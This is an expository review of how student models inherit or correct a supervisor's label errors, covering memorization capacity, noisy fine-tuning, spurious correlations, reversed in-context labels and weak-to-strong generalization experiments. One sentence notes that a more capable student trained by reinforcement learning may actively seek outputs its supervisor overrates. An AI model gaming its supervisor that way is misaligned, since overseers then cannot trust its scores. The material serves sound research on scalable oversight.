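In the experiment by Du and colleagues, similar inputs tend to share an answer, because the first digits of the two numbers nearly determine the first digit of their sum. That may be why their model learned the correct answers first.

Liu and Lu also report an early advantage for wrong labels on MNIST digits, but that evidence is weak because a network that had memorized nothing could produce the same numbers. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one pass over the data. If a network misclassifies 97.1% of the digits and the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine alternatives, it matches about 97.1/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. After the second pass, the network matched 46.3% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, where the same calculation predicts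 6.0%. Chance matches cannot explain the addition results, because each wrong label there was one of 112 possible wrong answers.

### Why larger models memorize faster

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how quickly small transformers memorize completely random labels. The number of passes depended mainly on one ratio, *f*, which is the amount of information in the labels divided by the amount the model can store. In the range they tested, from about 2% to 51%, the data roughly followed

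passes ≈ 12 e<sup>11.1*f*</sup>

A model needs about 3,100 passes over the data to memorize labels that take up half of its capacity. A model with twice that capacity memorizes the same labels in about 190 passes, and one with ten times the capacity does so in about 21. These estimates come from a curve fitted to measurements and aren't derived from how training works.

They compared these times with how long the same models took to learn division with remainders from correct examples. Small models learned the rule immediately, even when they had enough capacity to memorize all the answers. Large models first memorized the training answers and only later solved new problems, a delay known as grokking. As models grew, memorization sped up more than rule learning did. The model size at which the two times were equal was a good predictor of the size at which grokking began, though it was consistently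 somewhat off.

Models were more likely to learn the rule first when they had more data. A larger divisor also means a larger training set, and the fitted curves predicted that no model size would reliably memorize first with a divisor above about 168. At divisors of 197 and 199, no tested size memorized first in all ten of its runs.

Song and Ye did not mix correct and wrong labels in one dataset. If their result carries over to noisy labels, a larger student would have less time between learning the rule and fitting the errors, so a stopping point chosen for a small student could be too late for a large one. The image experiments suggest that training past the best stopping point may also do less harm in a large network.

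### How many errors fit in a language model

Researchers have studied memorization in language models mostly by looking at text the models can reproduce. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that models reproduce more of their training text when the model is larger, when a passage occurs more often in the data, or when the prompt quotes more of it. That year, Tirumala and colleagues found that larger language models also memorize faster, which Song and Ye's formula would explain.

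A model can reproduce a text without having memorized it. For example, it can correctly answer an addition problem from its training data because it knows how to add. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures memorization by compression. It counts how many bits the model saves in encoding a training text, beyond those saved by a reference model that captures the general patterns of the data.

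"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" measured the most a model can store by training transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits per sequence. As the datasets grew, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits when models were trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit, so doubling the precision added little. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

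On ordinary text, models memorized more of each passage when they had more parameters and less when the dataset was larger. With enough data and no duplicates, they could complete passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorized more than a tiny part of its training text.

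Labels from a supervisor take up far less space. Suppose raters make a million yes/no judgments and 25% are wrong at random. If the student already knows the true answers, it needs only enough information to tell which labels are wrong. For an error rate *p*, that is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per label, or 0.811 bits at 25%. The million labels then require about 811,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this takes up about 225,000 parameters, or 0.003% of a model with 7 billion.

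The estimate is rough because Morris and colleagues measured storage for random text, in models much smaller than today's. Song and Ye found a lower rate for random labels, about 0.785 bits per parameter, which would raise the requirement to about 1.03 million parameters. The estimate also assumes the student can give any answer on inputs outside the training set. Confining the errors to the training set, as in the earlier example with 100 yes/no features per input, would take about 21 million bits, or 5.8 million parameters at Morris and colleagues' rate. That is still less than 0.1% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model.

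A large model therefore has more than enough capacity to memorize its supervisor's errors. Whether it does depends less on that capacity than on how long it trains, how large its steps are and which solutions it tends to learn. In the gradient-flow example, doubling the step size makes the student fit the weak directions as much as doubling the number of steps does. Song and Ye's small models show that the kind of solution matters too, because they had enough capacity to memorize the answers but learned the rule first.

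The capacity measurements required very long training. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, which is more than 50,000 passes over a dataset of 36,000 sequences. For a dataset of eight million sequences, the same number of steps was about 256 passes, and their 8-million-parameter model stored only a little over half as much as it did from smaller datasets. They expected it to store more with further training.

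Fine-tuning usually involves only a few passes. Khan and Misri trained their language model for four passes, or 160 updates. At the storage rate Morris and colleagues found, storing every wrong label at 40% noise would have taken fewer than 2,000 of the model's 395 million parameters. Yet its top answers were correct on most test messages and its confidence was low, which suggests that it had not fitted most of the wrong labels.

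Additional training passes mainly made the same model more confident. Khan and Misri trained it on just 143 correctly labelled examples and compared the usual four passes with roughly 50. With more passes, accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points, within the range of chance, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6.7 to 20.6 points. However, strong pretrained students can overfit to a weaker model's labels even within a single pass.

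### Fine-tuning models of different sizes

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested three language models on sentiment classification, a task much like the company's. It flipped some labels on a set of reviews and measured accuracy on new reviews with correct labels.

| Model | Parameters | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
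| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The largest model lost the least accuracy at 40% noise, but the middle-sized one lost the most. Qwen2's 57.7% is close to the 60% that a student would score if it repeated errors at the rate in its training labels and answered every other question correctly. The other two models must have averaged out many of the errors.

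Other tasks gave different patterns. In translation, wrong reference sentences did proportionally more harm to GPT-2 than to the larger models. In question answering, replacing 40% of the answers with wrong ones lowered GPT-2's score from 35.5 to 31.6 and Llama-2's from 85.7 to 73.9, so the larger model lost more. But Llama-2 scored only 52.2 with 30% wrong answers, well below its score with 40%. This reversal suggests that chance differences between runs, or the training settings, had a large effect.

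The three models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size. All of GPT-2's weights were trained, while the other two models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Kim and colleagues (2024), cited in the paper, found that such methods are generally more robust to label noise and attributed this to their limited capacity for memorization. In the paper's own check, though, GPT-2 did about equally well at 40% noise with LoRA (73.9%) and with full training (75.5%). Limited capacity is also a doubtful explanation because even a million added weights could hold far more than the errors in a typical fine-tuning set if each stores anything like 3.6 bits.

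Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, tested more sizes, using 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on about 11,000 questions, with between 25% and 100% of the answers corrupted. Some corrupted answers were irrelevant, taken at random from other questions. Others were counterfactual, written by another language model to contradict what the question asked for.

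Larger, more capable models learned both kinds of corruption more readily, which Scaria and colleagues call a "capability curse". In the sentiment test, by contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model resisted flipped labels best. The two tests measured different things. A model that learns better from its training answers will also imitate wrong answers better when they make up most or all of the data, but in the sentiment test the correct label was always more common.

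The effect also depended on the kind of corruption. Averaged over the models, irrelevant answers became more common gradually as corruption increased, and the models gave them almost every time only when all the training answers were irrelevant. A random answer to one question gives little indication of how to answer another, so correct answers can outweigh random ones as long as enough correct ones remain. Counterfactual answers relate to their questions in a consistent way, which a model can learn and apply to new questions. The share of responses that followed this pattern levelled off at about 70%, and accuracy stayed at around 25% even at high levels of corruption.

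## Systematic errors and which of them a student inherits

Suppose the company could buy unlimited labels and train a student flexible enough to represent any function of a message's text. The raters' slips would cancel, but the student would still classify the kettle message as praise. To see why, split each label into three parts:

*y* = *f*(*x*) + *e*(*x*) + random error

Here *f* is the truth, *e* is the part of the raters' error that depends on the message, and the random error averages to zero. With enough data, a flexible student that minimizes squared error predicts the average label for each message, which is *f*(*x*) + *e*(*x*). Moving any amount from one function to the other leaves every label unchanged, so a student that learns only from the labels gives the same answers however the sum is divided between truth and error. More labels make the estimate of the sum more precise,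 and more parameters let the student fit it more closely, but neither separates the truth from the error.

The argument assumes that the student has only the labels and can represent everything. Prior knowledge can lead the student to the truth instead of the error, for example if pretraining has taught it that people rarely praise broken kettles. A limit on what the student can represent also helps if it excludes the error but not the truth. Otherwise the company needs another way to find the truth, such as calling the customer.

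Classification is more forgiving, because the student only has to find the right class, not the exact average. Suppose there are two classes, a message is truly a complaint with probability *p*, and raters flip its label with a probability *ρ*(*x*) that depends on the message but not on its true class. The share *q* of "complaint" labels then satisfies

*q* − ½ = (1 − 2*ρ*(*x*))(*p* − ½)

If *ρ*(*x*) is below 50% everywhere, *q* and *p* are always on the same side of ½, so the more common label is the right one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that for this kind of noise, minimizing errors on the noisy labels also leads to the best classifier for the true labels. For example, a student with enough data could learn the right label for a blurry X-ray even if doctors misread it 40% of the time.

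This guarantee no longer holds when the flip rate also depends on the true class, as it does when raters misread angry sarcasm but never sincere praise. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that, without further assumptions, the extra error can then stay proportional to the average noise rate no matter how many labeled examples there are. In the worst case, no method improves on minimizing errors on the noisy labels by more than a constant factor.

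Collecting several labels per message helps only if the raters' errors differ. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that with *C* classes, 2*C* − 1 noisy labels per example, or five for the company's three classes, are enough to recover the pattern of errors. But the proof assumes that the labels are drawn independently and depend only on the true class. If all five raters misread the kettle message as praise, their labels provide the same evidence as five labels for a sincere compliment.

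### Errors the student cannot represent

Suppose the raters now score each customer's satisfaction on a numerical scale. They score long messages 2 points too high and short ones 2 points too low. They also score 1 point too high in the morning and 1 point too low in the afternoon. If half the messages are long, half arrive in the morning, and length is unrelated to arrival time, the raters' average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5.

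The student is a linear model that sees the text but not the time of day, and the true scores can be computed from the text alone. After training on unlimited labels, it scores long messages 2 points too high, like the raters, because length helps to predict the labels. It cannot represent the morning error, which averages out across similar messages. Its average squared error is therefore 4. If the length error were 1 point and the time-of-day error were 2, the raters' average squared error would still be 5, but the student's would be 1.

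Geometrically, a linear student finds the function closest to the labels among those it can represent, which is called a projection. If *P* is the projection and the truth is representable, then

*P*(*f* + *e*) = *f* + *Pe*

The student keeps *Pe*, the part of the error inside its space, and drops the rest. The raters' morning error is perfectly predictable from the time of day, but it lies outside this student's space, so the student drops it as it would random error.

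An error can also enter the student's space through a correlated feature. If length and morning arrival have a correlation of 0.5, the student partly uses length as a stand-in for the time. In the original example, its error on length grows from 2 to 2.5 points, which makes its squared error 6.25. The raters' squared error rises to 7, because their two mistakes now tend to push scores in the same direction.

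Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general version of this result. They call the average squared difference between the student's answers and its supervisor's the misfit, and show that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

In the example with unrelated features, the misfit is 1, and 5 − 1 = 4. With the sizes swapped, the misfit is 4, and 5 − 4 = 1.

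The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth and that the functions it can represent form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The student chooses the function in this set closest to the supervisor's labels. Since the truth is in the set, a small step from the student's function towards the truth stays in the set and cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor. So the angle at the student's function between the directions to the truth and to the supervisor is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from student to truth plus the squared distance from student to supervisor.

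The convexity condition holds if fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer of a pretrained network. Charikar and colleagues add error terms for students that can only approximate the truth or that train on finite data. In their experiments, students' gains over their supervisors closely matched the misfit. The misfit is useful in practice because the company can measure it without any true labels.

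### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

A student can also disagree with its supervisor because it cannot represent the truth. If *A* is the squared size of the part of the truth outside the student's space, a projecting student's error is *A* plus the squared size of *Pe*, the part of the supervisor's error inside that space. The student beats its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error it drops is larger than the part of the truth it drops.

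Li and Cai give an example in which no one could tell from the labels which of these is larger. The inputs have three unrelated features *u*, *z* and *v*, each +1 or −1, and the student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The supervisor's label is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The truth is either ½*u* + *v* or its negative. The labels, the trained student and the misfit of 1 are the same in both cases, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in the first case and 3 lower in the second.

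They use the same framework to study how to choose among several supervisors. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 1 inside the student's space and 3 outside it, for a squared error of 10, while supervisor B has an error of 2 inside and none outside, for a squared error of 4. B is more accurate, but a student trained by B has a squared error of 4, and one trained by A has a squared error of only 1.

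Averaging the two supervisors' labels raises the same issue. If their errors are uncorrelated both inside and outside the student's space, the usual rule weights each supervisor by the inverse of its total squared error. This gives A 29% and B 71%, and the student has a squared error of about 2.1. Weights based only on the errors inside the student's space give A 80% and B 20%, and lower the student's squared error to 0.8. Li and Cai prove that the usual weights can be worse than the best ones by any factor.

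Finding the better weights requires some true labels, because only they show which errors survive in the student. The number of labels needed depends on how many independent ways the candidate students differ, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It does not grow with the dimension of the student's representation, so a small sample of true labels could be enough to choose among a few supervisors for a very large model. The theory covers only linear students trained with squared error, not the fine-tuning of a whole network.

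### Students that can represent more

In the linear setting, a student given a new feature recovers the part of the truth along that feature but also inherits the supervisor's error along it. With unlimited labels, the feature helps exactly when the truth along it is larger than the error.

If the student in the scoring example could also see the time of day, its squared error would rise from 4 to 5, since the true scores don't depend on the time. But if morning customers really were 2 points more satisfied than the text suggests, and afternoon customers 2 points less, a student that couldn't see the time would have an error of 4 + 4 = 8, and seeing it would lower the error to 5. A student able to represent everything always has the same error as the supervisor, which is 5.

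The effect of recognizing sarcasm depends on how the student classified messages before. A student that relies only on positive words already labels sarcastic complaints as praise, as its raters do, so recognizing sarcasm doesn't change its answers. But a smaller student might rely on words like "broken" and correctly label the kettle message a complaint. A larger student could learn that the raters label sarcastic complaints as praise, and start getting them wrong.

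The number of parameters alone does not determine how much of a supervisor's error a student inherits. Charikar and colleagues argue that a model's strength comes from the quality of its representation, and found that a less expressive model can have a better representation when data is scarce. A good representation might capture the truth in a few strong features and leave the supervisor's errors in weak ones. Early stopping or penalties on large weights would then suppress the weak features.

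Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, reach a more favourable conclusion about size, without assuming convexity or a representable truth. They treat the supervisor as one of many that training could have produced, and average the answers of all supervisors that could have led to the same student. If the student matches that average, its expected error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the expected misfit. In an example using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, a sufficiently large student approaches this average without copying its supervisor exactly.

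The larger student does better in this example because it removes random variation among the supervisors it could have had. If all of those supervisors would misread sarcasm, their average would too, so averaging would not help with the company's shared blind spot. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because a more capable student may actively find outputs that its supervisor overrates.

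### Errors that conflict with nearby correct labels

A student that can represent a supervisor's mistake may still not copy it if copying would mean contradicting correct labels on similar inputs. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) develop this idea using film reviews in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if they appear equally often.

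The rule would mislabel "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive but correctly label "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can match only one of these labels. If correctly labelled paraphrases are common enough, the student matches more of its training labels by calling both reviews negative.

They measure this with an expansion constant *c*. Whenever some version of the student could get a sufficiently large share of the correctly labelled reviews in one class right, the paraphrases of those reviews must include at least *c* times that share of the mislabelled reviews. With *c* = 0.85, a student that gets 90% of the correctly labelled reviews right and always gives paraphrases the same answer must also get at least 76% of the mislabelled ones right.

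One test of the theory used IMDb film reviews, with a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model as the student. The table covers reviews that the rule had labelled and gives the student's worst result from five runs.

| True class | Rule's error | Measured *c* | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted both outcomes, but the values of *c* came from a heuristic search, so the true values may be lower. Among reviews the rule had not labelled, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones.

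Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would correct none of the rule's mistakes, despite being much simpler than the pretrained student. Whether a student corrects them depends on which reviews it treats as similar.

The same applies to the kettle message. If the student groups messages by the problem they describe, it places this one near "my third kettle has broken", which raters label correctly, so the correct labels can outweigh the wrong one. If it groups them by tone, it places this one near other sarcastic messages, all labelled "praise". A large pretrained model can probably do both, and the theory does not predict which grouping fine-tuning will favour.

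### Comparing errors at the same rate

Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones at the same error rate. In Khan and Misri's message-sorting experiment, uniformly random errors in 20% of the labels lowered the pretrained model's score by 3.4 percentage points. The score fell by 7.4 points when the errors, still in 20% of the labels, always replaced a given correct option with the same wrong one, chosen because models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose it.

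Label counts explain part of the difference. On the task with 12 topics, uniform errors give each wrong topic 1.8% of the labels, so the correct topic leads by 78 percentage points. If all the errors go to one wrong topic, the lead is 60 points. Data requirements grow with the inverse square of the lead, as described earlier, so with these concentrated errors the student needs 2.8 times as many labels as it would without errors, compared with 1.6 times for uniform errors. The correct label is still the most common in both cases, so unlimited data would remove the harm.

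The alternatives were also easy to confuse with the correct answers, and no run separated the effect of this from the effect of concentrating the errors. Each noise condition was run only once. Khan and Misri also chose the alternatives using the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. But concentrated errors resemble real disagreements. When a language model from another family relabelled the test items, it chose the same tempting alternative in 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions.

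Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, compared errors where a model supervises itself. They trained a small transformer to add numbers, had it answer slightly longer problems, and trained it further on its own answers. The model tended to drop digits near the end of an answer, and its wrong digits were usually off by one.

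To measure the harm, they mixed artificial errors into the training data and continued for five more rounds. Some wrong answers were random numbers of the right length, and others imitated the model's own mistakes by dropping or slightly changing the last digits. At the same error rate, the imitations did more damage. A model could learn "leave out a digit near the end" as a rule and apply it to longer problems, but random wrong answers contain no such rule. The imitations only approximate the model's real mistakes, which probably depend on the problem in more complicated ways.

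The same study shows two ways to remove a model's errors without true answers. Five models trained separately on shorter problems averaged only 31% accuracy when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers. When at least four of them agreed on an answer, it was correct 93.3% of the time, so most of their mistakes were not shared. For ordinary addition, performance collapsed after a few rounds unless Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were much shorter than the others. With that filter, a model that started with ten-digit problems stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. The filter works because the researchers knew that sums of long numbers are long, which was information the labels did not contain.

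When mistakes were not filtered out, the model became less likely with each round to correct wrong answers it had already trained on. It still often solved new and longer problems, treating the wrong answers as exceptions. In work covered in the next section, Burns and colleagues also compared different patterns of artificial errors, using much larger models.

### Shortcuts that work for most examples

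A student can learn a systematic error even when every label is correct. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, a student can classify most of them correctly by the background and then fail on a waterbird photographed on land. Researchers call the link between background and label a spurious correlation.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models could do worse on exceptions to a common pattern. In one dataset, the task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The researchers weighted the rare groups more heavily in training, so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. As width increased, average error fell, but the error on the worst group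 rose above 60%.

Their explanation is that large models tend to learn solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. Suppose a rule based on the background fits all but 50 of 1,000 bird photographs, and a rule based on the bird itself fits all but 100, because some birds are hard to see. A small student cannot memorize the 50 exceptions to the background rule, and because those exceptions carry extra weight in training, it has to learn the bird rule. A large student can use the background rule and memorize the exceptions, which achieves zero training error with less memorization than the bird rule would require.

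Simulations supported this account. When the groups were the same size, or when the misleading feature carried no information, larger models did better on the worst group too. Discarding most of the common examples also helped. A large model trained on under 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

Larger models did worse on rare groups only when training gave those groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that with ordinary training, models of every size did poorly on the worst group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) then tested ordinary training more widely. Larger models trained from scratch did no worse on rare groups, and larger pretrained models consistently did better on both the waterbird photographs and a set of sentence pairs. Pretraining may make the intended feature easier to use, so that a shortcut no longer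 greatly reduces how much the model has to memorize.

An ordinary test set may not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for linear regression that relying on a spurious feature can lower the test error if the test data have the same correlation as the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 kinds of spurious correlation and found that even the best often relied on the shortcut. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with new kinds of correlation but lowered overall performance.

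Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced similar failures to particular training examples. The data for Tülu 3, an open language model, included about 250 prompts with false premises, such as asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The correct response was to reject the premise. The trained model also rejected true premises in the same format, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those prompts or adding similar questions with true premises made this mistake less frequent.

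All 250 of those labels were right, but together they fitted the rule "deny that the person invented it" as well as the intended rule. Tülu 3 also wrote unrequested code when prompts used formal, elaborate words, which were concentrated in its coding data. "Elucidate", for example, appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Murray and colleagues found similar behaviour in commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

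Shortcuts also affect students that learn from weaker models. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyse a student trained on a supervisor's labels, where the two models' training data can contain different shares of rare examples. Both models can represent the truth, but the student's pretrained features separate relevant from misleading information more cleanly. If the two shares are equal, the student always outperforms its supervisor given enough labels. If they differ, the student may not outperform its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

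If sarcastic messages were rare in the supervisor's training data, the company could therefore reduce the student's advantage by collecting many more of them for the student, because the supervisor would be labelling more of the cases it handles badly. Liu and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in experiments on real images. Retraining the student on only the examples where it was most confident consistently improved results across ten pairs of models, without anyone identifying the rare examples. That can work only if the student's confident answers are mostly right, which nobody can confirm from the labels alone.

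### Flipped labels in a prompt

Reversing the labels on examples in a prompt directly tests whether a model relies on its prior knowledge or follows its supervisor. The researcher shows the model several film reviews with every label reversed, then asks it to classify a new one. The model answers correctly if it ignores the labels and wrongly if it learns the reversed rule.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that larger models were more likely to follow reversed labels on the examples in their prompts. The accuracies reported here are measured against the correct labels and averaged over several two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class. Reversing the labels barely changed small models' accuracy, but that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Versions of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, although versions also trained to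 follow instructions never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, also stopped at around 50%, so parameter count was not the only factor.

Training can change this behaviour without changing a model's size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training that teaches models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols. At every size tested, this training restored much of the ability to follow reversed labels that models had lost during instruction training, even though the further training contained no reversed labels.

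Later work found that some small models can also learn reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion parameters learned tasks with flipped labels from the prompt, although transformers improved most as the number of examples grew. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters were less flexible. With eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, close to chance. A single reversed example lowered accuracy on such tasks by only 5 to 10 points, so accuracy was falling as examples were added, and eight may have been too few to show its final level, since the 2023 experiments used 32.

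These results suggest why greater capability can be a disadvantage when the supervisor is consistently wrong. Small models answered correctly because they learned little from the examples. A model that can work out a rule from a few labels can do so even when the supervisor's rule is wrong. But the effect may not carry over to fine-tuning, because text in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and a model may reasonably take reversed labels as an instruction about how to answer.

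Models can also follow the labels in a prompt without learning any rule. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) with eight examples that all had the same label, which was the wrong answer to the test question. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, from 86% to 0%, mainly because it had been the most accurate with balanced examples. Its accuracy was 42% when one of the eight examples had the other label.

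In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smaller models, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, even when the final output was wrong. Later layers replaced it with the label from the prompt. Replacing parts of the model's internal activity with those from a run with balanced examples largely restored the normal output, so the model had computed the right answer before giving the one its examples suggested.

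## Large pretrained models trained on a weaker model's labels

Given enough labels, the linear students in the previous section repeat whatever part of a supervisor's error they can represent. A large pretrained language model can represent almost any mistake a smaller one makes, so in the long run it should do no better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that after ordinary, short fine-tuning the larger model usually does better, by an amount that varied greatly between tasks.

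### The founding experiment

The OpenAI team used pretrained models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The models ranged from about the level of GPT-2 to GPT-4 itself. The supervisor trained on half of each task's examples and labelled the other half for the student. On most tasks it gave soft labels, meaning probabilities such as "70% yes".

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on topics such as sentiment, common sense and ethics. The researchers turned each dataset into yes/no questions, balanced so that guessing scores about 50%. In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and had to give the best next move. In reward modelling, it predicted which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred. Developers use such predictions to score responses in reinforcement learning. The "true" labels in this task are the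 raters' choices, so they contain errors too.

| Task | PGR | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

PGR can fall even when the student does not get worse, because a stronger student also has a higher ceiling. Burns and colleagues showed this in a small image experiment, in which AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labelled photographs for two newer networks that had learned from unlabelled images.

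| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The stronger student ended up more accurate but recovered less of its gap. The experiment also partly addresses the concern that the pretraining text for the language tasks probably contained similar questions and answers, because these image students outperformed their supervisor even though they had never seen a classification label.

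On chess, accuracy itself flattened and may have fallen as students grew, so a higher ceiling isn't the whole explanation. Some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning, so the weak labels had damaged an ability the models already had.

On chess, it helped to train through intermediate models instead of training the largest model directly on the weakest model's labels. The researchers trained an intermediate model on those labels, a larger intermediate model on the first one's answers, and the largest model on the second one's answers. Accuracy then kept rising with student size. The same method improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling, where a large gap between supervisor and student had not lowered PGR in the first place.

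### Fewer copied mistakes, but more overfitting

Agreement is the share of new examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. If the supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of examples, so it repeats at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

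Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, in all three kinds of task and at every model size, so the students were repeating some of the supervisors' errors. But larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, and on the language tasks the difference was especially clear on questions the supervisor got wrong. This is surprising if greater capacity leads to more copying.

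They also found that large gaps in strength between student and supervisor led to overfitting. In reward modelling, a much stronger student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then dropped well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so repeated exposure to individual wrong labels can't explain the drop. It must have learned patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new examples.

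Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it would have raised PGR by about 15 points over training to the end, and by about 10 over stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. This wasn't a usable method, because finding the best moment requires true labels.

The two findings are compatible because one compares students of different sizes and the other follows a single student through training. Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of answers wrong, and every student gets the other 70% right.

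| Student | Mistakes repeated at best moment | Mistakes repeated at end | Accuracy at best moment | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Large | 40% | 55% | 88% | 83.5% |

In this invented example, only the large student overfits, yet it still repeats fewer mistakes than the small one at the end.

A plausible explanation is that training fits some patterns before others. A large pretrained model may already represent the task along strong directions and a smaller model's peculiar mistakes along weak ones, so it would learn the task first and the mistakes later. A student of about the supervisor's size would make many of the same mistakes from the start, so learning the rest would reduce its accuracy less. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they suggest that smaller models' errors may be hard for pretrained models to fit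 when fine-tuning data is limited.

One of their measurements fits the idea that a student can still represent the correct answer when it gives a wrong one. On a subset of the language tasks, they used true labels to train a linear classifier on the model's last internal layer. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original pretrained model and 78% of the time after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract. The 78% was clearly better than the fine-tuned student's own answers and not far below the 82% from full fine-tuning on true labels.

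### Changing the kind of error

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error matters by making sets of artificial labels with the same error rate but different patterns of mistakes.

One test used linear classifiers built on the internal features of a mid-sized pretrained model to answer science questions from the SciQ dataset. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student had all of them, so the student could imitate the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student barely improved on the supervisor and repeated many of its mistakes.

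The researchers then randomly flipped true labels until the error rate matched the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels was far more accurate than the labels were. They also randomly flipped some of the answers of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been without the flips. The student averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as a projecting student would.

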